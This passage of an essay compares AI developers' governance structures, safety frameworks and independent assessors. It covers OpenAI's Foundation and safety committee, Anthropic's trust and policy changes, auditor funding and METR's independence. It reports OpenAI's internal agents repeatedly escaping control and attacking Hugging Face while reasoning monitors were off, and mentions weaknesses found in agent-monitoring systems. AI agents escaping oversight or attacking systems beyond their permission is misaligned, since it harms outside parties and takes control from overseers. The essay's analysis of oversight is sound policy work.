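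This is a strong rule, but it depends on what the mission means. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that an early release serves the mission because the revenue pays for research, or because a less careful company would otherwise get there first. The rule stops directors from citing profit as a reason, but they can still make the same decision for other reasons. A scholar of non-profit accountability also noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

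The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trust. OpenAI had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve its actions on safety. The committee can order the company to halt a release even if the model is within the limits in OpenAI's own framework. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

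The committee could halt a release over Altman's objection without persuading the company's board or replacing anybody. The Foundation's board could later reduce the committee's authority, but it would have to tell California's attorney general before making any significant change. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

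Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a public official watching over it. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and either side can take a dispute about the agreement to court. But the Foundation's board may give up its special shares. If it does, the Foundation loses its guaranteed control over who sits on the company's board and its right to block steps such as selling the business. The agreement doesn't tie the safety committee's powers, or the rule against considering shareholders' profits, to those shares.

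### How OpenAI's safety committee has used its power

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. The testimony appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

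Kolter's sworn statement is the best evidence that either structure has held back a model, and the group reporting it had no reason to flatter OpenAI. But nobody has published which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short for anyone to mind.

The committee's record on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is less encouraging. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning weren't running during these tests.

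The coalition couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could lawfully have intervened. But that authority is of little use if its members hear about dangerous work only afterwards. They are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they had any staff of their own.

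OpenAI has since made its internal checks more demanding. A model now goes through three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers) and needs a safety review to move from one to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

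These reviews make it less likely that a model reaches customers simply because nobody thought to object, but they don't make the reviewers independent. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by the Foundation's committee, but it didn't explain which decisions must go to the committee. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding the model shows the company can hold back a finished product, but not whether the committee had any part in the decision.

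Delaware's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about a year after approving the restructuring, according to Karl Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). In November, California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

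No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's first page cites state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement. California could have brought such a case against any company, so the suit doesn't yet show how enforceable the special promises are.

### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft have no outside trust or foundation that chooses their directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that the talks had ended without one. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and its investors elect the whole board every year.

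Google and Microsoft rely on internal policies instead of such structures. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, describes capability levels at which a model needs stronger protection and leaves the response to internal councils. Microsoft published a similar framework in February 2025. Its executives make release decisions, while a board committee oversees the company's wider policy on responsible AI. Directors at both companies can take safety seriously, since a disaster would also be bad for shareholders, but nobody outside the ordinary chain of command has the job of putting safety first.

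Google and Microsoft earn most of their money from businesses such as advertising, office software and cloud services, so delaying one AI model would hurt them less than it would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI. This advantage doesn't come from their company structure, and it doesn't ensure that they will be cautious. The head of Google DeepMind has voiced concerns similar to Amodei's about any one company slowing down without government rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

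### How Anthropic has rewritten its safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds when it finds them. In principle, a framework protects safety decisions from commercial pressure because the company makes them before it knows what they will cost. That protection is weak if the company can change the framework whenever it likes.

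In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer contained that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

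Anthropic gave competition as the main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member objected to the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied up because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and a commitment is likewise meant to hold a company to a decision it may later want to abandon.

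Competition can be a real reason to continue developing a model. If Anthropic had stopped and OpenAI hadn't, the world would still have had a dangerous model, and Anthropic would have had less influence over it. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each company may continue because the others are continuing, none of their frameworks will stop any of them.

Some people dispute that Anthropic ever promised to pause alone. In comments on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter conceded that a text explaining such commitments had discussed escape clauses. But the commenter thought it would be strange to read a promise to delay development "if needed" as silently excluding cases where rivals didn't delay.

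Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and thought this would make later agreements between laboratories harder. He also credited the old policy with leading to stronger safeguards and introducing an idea that rivals copied and that California and New York then put into law. He thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before breaking the commitment.

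In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. A roadmap is easier to check than a general promise if its goals have dates. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the system on 6 October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and missing the goal wouldn't have stopped any release.

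Anthropic has since moved back towards restraint. In October it promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. The pause shows that a company can be cautious without a binding rule, but Anthropic can end it whenever it wants.

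### How OpenAI has rewritten its safety framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also become stricter in some ways and looser in others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the levels of danger to two. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development. The update also moved the risk of AI persuading people, for example in political campaigns, from the framework to OpenAI's rules on how customers may use its products.

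The same version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk didn't rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI gave itself, in writing, the kind of flexibility that Anthropic adopted ten months later. The Decoder also noted that the internal advisory group only makes recommendations and that management makes the final decision.

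In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on tests, but the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The newer one also mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older one covers models that staff use inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

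Both documents remain in force, so OpenAI can reply that it hasn't withdrawn any promise. But breaking the newer framework can lead to penalties under the California law. A company risks little by being generous in a promise nobody can enforce, but the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, extending its monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the changes were partly a response to the attack and also part of a wider tightening of its rules as its models grew more capable.

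On 1 September OpenAI classified a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework was supposed to specify the safeguards for such a model before one existed. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was instead improvising them "at the moment of need". Improvised safeguards can still be good, but OpenAI was choosing them while it had a valuable model waiting for release, which a framework is meant to prevent.

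In these examples, both companies cited competitors when they loosened a commitment, and OpenAI's clearest tightening came after an accident. There is no public evidence that an investor asked for any of these changes. Competition for customers is enough to explain them, and neither a trust nor a foundation removes competitive pressure.

### Objections to the trust

Anthropic's critics have argued for years that too little is public about its Long-Term Benefit Trust for anyone to rely on it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the required majority is easy to reach, the trustees have power only as long as shareholders allow it.

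The prospectus resolves part of this objection. It discloses how many directors the trust elects and that Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general votes, so the two companies can't abolish the trust by voting together. But the override remains, now held by founders and employees instead of outside investors. Anthropic's defenders would say that a company needs some protection against trustees who behave badly, because the trustees don't answer to voters or shareholders and have nothing of their own to lose. The 2023 account also described the trust as a "modest experiment", and experiments usually include a way to stop them.

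The public may have no way to make the trustees do their job. Anthropic's description in TIME says the trustees "must" use their powers to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. But according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, those entitled to enforce the trust agreement are the company itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders, whose interests the trustees are supposed to weigh against the public's. A shareholder seems more likely to sue the trustees for being too cautious than for not being cautious enough.

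Under OpenAI's arrangement, which has no equivalent at Anthropic, a public official can demand information and check that the committee still has its powers without judging whether a model is safe. This partly answers the possible objection that a legal duty would achieve little because judges are poorly placed to assess a model's safety.

Another concern is that the founders' wealth depends on the share price. Each of the seven had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares in September, counting some options and shares they had yet to receive. At the offer price of $83, that is about $20 billion each. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper.

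The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. After the same fall in the share price, each founder would personally lose about $400 million, and the charities would lose the other $1.6 billion. The pledge does reduce the founders' personal incentive, but someone who plans to spend a fortune on curing disease may want it to grow as much as someone who plans to keep it, and may feel more justified in wanting that. By the medical committee's definition, the conflict is smaller but still exists.

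Amodei wrote in November that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". If so, it makes sense to protect careful founders from investors who might replace them. The founders' defence of the structure therefore relies on public confidence in the seven of them, and it weakens as they leave.

### Objections to the Foundation

OpenAI's critics worry more about who sits on its boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company they are supposed to supervise, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring. The agreement with California required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. Directors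 who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the research on auditors gives little reason to expect training to remove unconscious bias.

Some directors also have financial interests. The *Report Card* states that Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

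The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the board decide who counts as independent. A customer such as a bank that uses OpenAI's models has good reason to want them safe, but it also has reason to want new models quickly, and its own business would suffer if the committee halted a product it depended on.

The coalition Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the OpenAI Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors isn't exclusive, which suggests that other shareholders may be able to remove a director in some circumstances. Directors who expect shareholders to do so have a reason to keep them happy, even though the safety rule forbids considering shareholders' profits. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive a stock market listing.

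Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, doubt that any such arrangement can work alone. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-regulation without outside oversight would be unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". Their board had no duty to make money for shareholders and had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

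## Outside assessors and who pays them

Good outside oversight, which Toner and McCauley wanted, would make a developer's motives matter much less, because a claim that anyone can check requires no trust in the company. But few of the most important safety claims are so easy to check. The evidence may be in internal records or unreleased models, and some of it would help attackers if published. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that transparency can't solve this alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. They want auditors to examine the confidential evidence and publish conclusions that other people can rely on, as accountants do with company accounts. People would then have to trust the auditors, who might depend on the developers too.

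### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence of how much an auditor's source of income matters. The state required many industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which then reported to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied 473 plants and picked about half of them at random for the new system, which made four changes:

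- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests the auditors chose numbers that would pass. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

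The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was largely the arrangement rather than a few dishonest firms.

Because the researchers made all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool alone. The repeated measurements, which were possible because an engineer could return to the same chimney, may have mattered just as much. A second assessor can rerun some tests of an AI model, but no instrument can measure whether a company's staff would ignore a warning. The Gujarat results are strong evidence that auditors shade their reports to please the companies that hire them, but weaker evidence that a central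 pool would fix this for AI.

Financial markets had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on the ratings and bought risky mortgage debt labelled as very safe.

### How much an audit can establish

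An audit of an AI company could be anything from a few weeks of testing to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and company statements taken largely at face value | Gaps between written policy and practice, secret training runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
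| AAL-2 | Months | Evidence the auditor gathers, such as repeated company tests, staff interviews and decision records | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring and a right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

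Only AAL-4 comes close to making trust in the company unnecessary, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought it wasn't yet feasible. They described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

A reassuring result at AAL-1 is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is safe. An auditor might honestly report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but a more skilled team, or the same team with more time, might still find one.

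An accurate audit of one system can also mislead readers about the company as a whole. A developer may have one well-protected public model and several less protected ones that only its staff use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, so an audit of the public version of ChatGPT could have been accurate and still missed them. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies, including how they use their own models and who makes the decisions.

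Outside audits are limited more by a shortage of qualified people than by money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. An audit costing $5 million a year would be less than 0.01% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers for the year to September 2027.

### Rules to keep auditors independent

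Paying an auditor the same fee whatever the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect to lose the next contract, or access to the next model, if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues therefore borrowed several more rules from accounting. Under these rules, auditors shouldn't sell consulting to the companies they audit, and people should wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor.

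Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for a large share of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet in an industry with so few leading companies. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for smaller AI companies.

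Share ownership is even more awkward. Brundage and colleagues proposed that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, but that other members of an audit team could keep their shares if they disclosed them. They acknowledged in a footnote that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in frontier developers, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Kalkar and colleagues endorsed a stricter rule that would bar anyone from helping to assess a company if they or an immediate family member directly owned its shares.

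Brundage and colleagues also noted that former employees of private companies can't easily sell their shares. Anthropic's listing weakens this excuse for its former staff, who will be able to sell on the stock market once any restrictions expire.

Some of these ideas are already in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires assessors to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also says that payment shouldn't depend on results and that assessors should be free to choose their methods. Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to adopt, but in experiments by Cain and colleagues it sometimes left people worse off.

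The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* are weakest on the point that the Gujarat experiment tested. They let a developer choose and pay its auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2. The money has to come from someone else only from AAL-3 upwards, a level that was still out of reach. Brundage and colleagues recognised the danger and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but didn't recommend a payment model because there was too little evidence to choose one.

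Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they might gain work if audits became normal. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run policy research at OpenAI. He now heads AVERI, which endorsed an Illinois law requiring audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These interests would be a better reason to doubt the paper if it had not also called for restrictions on auditors.

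### METR and its donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that donors pay for its work. These donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that it received about $17 million through that philanthropic programme in 2024. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

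METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's "conflicting incentives" in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*.

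Barnes also listed free use of the companies' models, which METR still accepts. METR describes this as "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for) and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for testing. Replacing these tokens would be expensive for an organisation that studies AI agents, so a developer that has never paid METR still has something valuable to withdraw.

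In September 2026, days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, the writer Kevin Bass attacked METR's independence in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. He alleged that METR ultimately depended on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn supported METR. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarised the post but said that Protos had not evaluated its accuracy.

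Moskovitz replied that his family's Anthropic shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares hadn't literally gone to his organisation. METR says in its policy that it has never been paid for assessments that identify a company, and that it seeks "broad and independent funders".

Moskovitz's reply confirms that his foundation owns Anthropic shares. According to Protos, Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. It is also public that Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving's biggest funder. It is much less certain that either organisation supports METR. Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* states that both do but cites no document. METR's donor list includes neither, though it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, whose money can come from donors METR doesn't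 name.

Protos also wrote that METR had "annualized funding commitments" of $142 million, a figure it got by doubling the $71 million METR had raised in six months. This is misleading because donors often promise money over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

If the link exists, the foundation's interest could be large. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 0.8% of Anthropic is worth $16 billion, although later share sales may have reduced the percentage. If a METR report lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, the foundation would lose $800 million on paper, more than eleven times what METR raised in those six months. As with the charity pledge by Anthropic's founders, giving up the personal gain doesn't remove the interest in the share price.

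But a donor who pays for warnings about AI presumably wants to hear them, and METR would have other donors if one left. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to the companies involved. In March 2026 it described several new weaknesses that a staff member had found in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported similar weaknesses at OpenAI. Each exercise took three weeks. These reports make it hard to argue that METR simply approves whatever companies do, but they describe faults that a company can fix. A finding that Anthropic shouldn't release a finished model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

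METR's personal ties to Anthropic are better documented than its financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano. Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Protos reported that David Sacks told Amodei to "stop pretending METR is independent".

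Kalkar and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem. Assessors and developers' staff often know each other socially and think alike about AI's dangers, which could create a "monoculture". This might make METR more alarmed about AI, more generous to Anthropic, or both. Rules about fees or shares would not prevent these effects. METR gets none of its revenue from developers, and nobody has alleged that its staff own Anthropic shares, so it would easily pass the tests that Brundage and colleagues borrowed from accounting.

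METR could settle the question about its donors by publishing who they are and how much each gives. But according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality policy also covers funding information, with levels ranging from public to tightly restricted. Some donors have good reasons for privacy, but METR asks outsiders to trust its word about its independence while it withholds part of the evidence.

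The question will become harder because other Anthropic employees, like the founders, plan large donations to charity. In *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Transformer expected much of this money to reach nonprofits close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong ties to AI safety. (Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.) METR's ban covers gifts that developers' employees make or direct, but it doesn't obviously cover money that an employee has already given to a foundation, if the foundation then chooses on its own to fund METR.

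### FrontierMath

Mathematics should be one of the easiest subjects for checking an AI company's claims. In November 2024 the research nonprofit Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems with definite answers that a computer could mark. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

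Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about then, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

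No one has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. The public version wasn't the model OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the gap is poor evidence of cheating. But it does show that readers could conclude little from the original score, even though a computer had marked every answer.

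Epoch made the score easier to check by withholding the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model solved 40% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had but only 10% of equally hard ones whose solutions OpenAI lacked, people would have strong reason to suspect that the model had learned the answers in training. This check works whatever OpenAI's motives are, but someone other than OpenAI has to run it.

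A disclosure rule like AEF-1's might have prevented the embarrassment if it had overridden the confidentiality clause. OpenAI could delay disclosure because it wrote that clause into the contract. An assessor who accepts such a clause lets the developer decide when the public learns of the conflict.

Epoch AI is now more open about its funding than METR. Its *Funders* page lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, of which $70,000 was for FrontierMath. The sort of connection that Bass alleged at METR therefore exists at Epoch, which assesses Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'. Because the connection is public, readers can take it into account when judging Epoch's comparisons.

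### Who chooses, who publishes and who can end access

How much an assessor can say depends on more than who pays it. A donor-funded assessor may still need the developer's permission to publish, and a government laboratory may still need the developer to give it access to a model. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who can publish | Who can end access |
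|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | The developer | The assessor, within a contract that may restrict what it says | The developer, for example by not renewing the contract |
| Donors pay (METR) | The developer and the assessor, who must both agree | The assessor, but the developer may decide which confidential evidence it can reveal | The developer; donors can also withdraw their money |
| A government tests | The government, usually with the developer's consent | The government | The developer, unless a law compels access |
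| A pooled fund pays (proposed) | The fund's administrator | The assessor, which must issue a public statement | Neither side alone; an arbitrator settles disputes |
| Embedded evaluators | So far, the developer | Depends on the contract, and already in dispute | The developer, when the agreement ends or by cancelling it |

Under four of the five arrangements, the developer can end access. Brundage and colleagues warned that assessors who need a good relationship with the developer to see its next model may avoid findings that could damage that relationship. Paying assessors from another source removes one reason to be lenient, but they still depend on the developer for access.

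One advantage of payment by developers is that it can grow with the industry. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as they are in more established industries. METR refuses such payments, which makes hiring harder. Barnes wrote that it had to compete with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limited its hiring, especially as the companies' salaries soared. A strictly independent assessor with too few experts may miss problems that a well-paid contractor would find.

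METR's work also shows the limits on what donor-funded assessors can publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read confidential evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. The companies could approve which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions, according to METR. This is a reasonable compromise, and much better than Epoch's original contract with OpenAI. However, a company could still weaken a harsh conclusion by refusing to release the evidence that would convince readers.

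According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, and publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers do. But governments also have interests, such as attracting AI companies and keeping military uses secret, and a new government can cut the budget.

### How a pooled fund would work

The pooled fund is the closest of the five to the Gujarat experiment. Kalkar and colleagues set out a version for independent verification organisations, the licensed assessors that several governments are considering:

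1. A law would require developers to pay fees into the fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments.
2. A separate administrator would invite assessors to bid. Each bid would include a plan stating what the assessor would test and what evidence it needed.
3. The administrator would compare costs only among assessors that were technically good enough, and could rotate the work among them.
4. The developer could object to an assessor because of a documented conflict or missing qualification, but couldn't choose a replacement.
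5. The fund would pay for completed stages of work. An assessor wouldn't earn more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.

Assessors could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If they could only report whether they had found problems, a developer could pass by withholding documents.

This proposal differs from the Gujarat experiment in a few ways. The fund would choose assessors by quality, while the researchers in Gujarat assigned them at random. Bidders would therefore have reason to please the administrator, so the administrator's independence would matter a great deal. The body that licenses the assessors would check some of their assessments afterwards, but it would mostly examine how they had worked, without a simple measurement to compare their findings with. The fund also depends on a law, because companies that contribute voluntarily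 can stop. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

The AI industry already has a small pooled fund, but it pays for research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as an industry body. The grants average about $450,000, roughly the price of one AAL-1 audit, and support projects such as tools for detecting deceptive AI agents. A fund like this can help assessors develop better methods, but it gives no one the power to send an assessor into an unwilling company.

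### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. That month it also made an eight-week agreement to give METR access to staff and internal transcripts, according to Protos. Anthropic also arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer commissioning and paying its own assessor.

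Accenture has more at stake than an ordinary contractor. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, so Accenture has reason to want customers to think Claude is safe. An accounting firm in that position would face rules against auditing Anthropic, and Brundage and colleagues propose keeping assessments strictly separate from other commercial services. METR's free use of Claude is a smaller conflict, because METR doesn't earn more when Anthropic sells more.

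Embedded evaluators can see things that other assessors can't. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said its confidential evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all of this. Someone working inside the company can notice a document that nobody offered, or ask the engineer at the next desk why a monitor is switched off.

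Working so closely with a company's staff could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, getting to know the client beforehand made no significant difference to advisers' bias. This is mildly reassuring, but those advisers had met their clients only briefly, while embedded evaluators may spend months with people they like and may later want to work for.

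The most important terms are still vague. On 15 October, Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves open who decides how much is enough. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. METR's agreement with Anthropic also lasts eight weeks, so METR must soon ask for another one and has the most reason to be tactful while it is writing its report.

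Embedding and a pooled fund would work better together, because embedding gives an assessor better access and the fund stops the developer from choosing the assessor. The fund could choose and pay the evaluators, and a contract or law could require the developer to admit them for a fixed term that it couldn't shorten. The evaluators would also need permission to raise concerns outside the chain of command. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have questioned the staff's advice to let tests continue before the Hugging Face attack, but could have done little about it without the right to tell the Foundation's safety committee or a regulator.

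## What regulators and laws require

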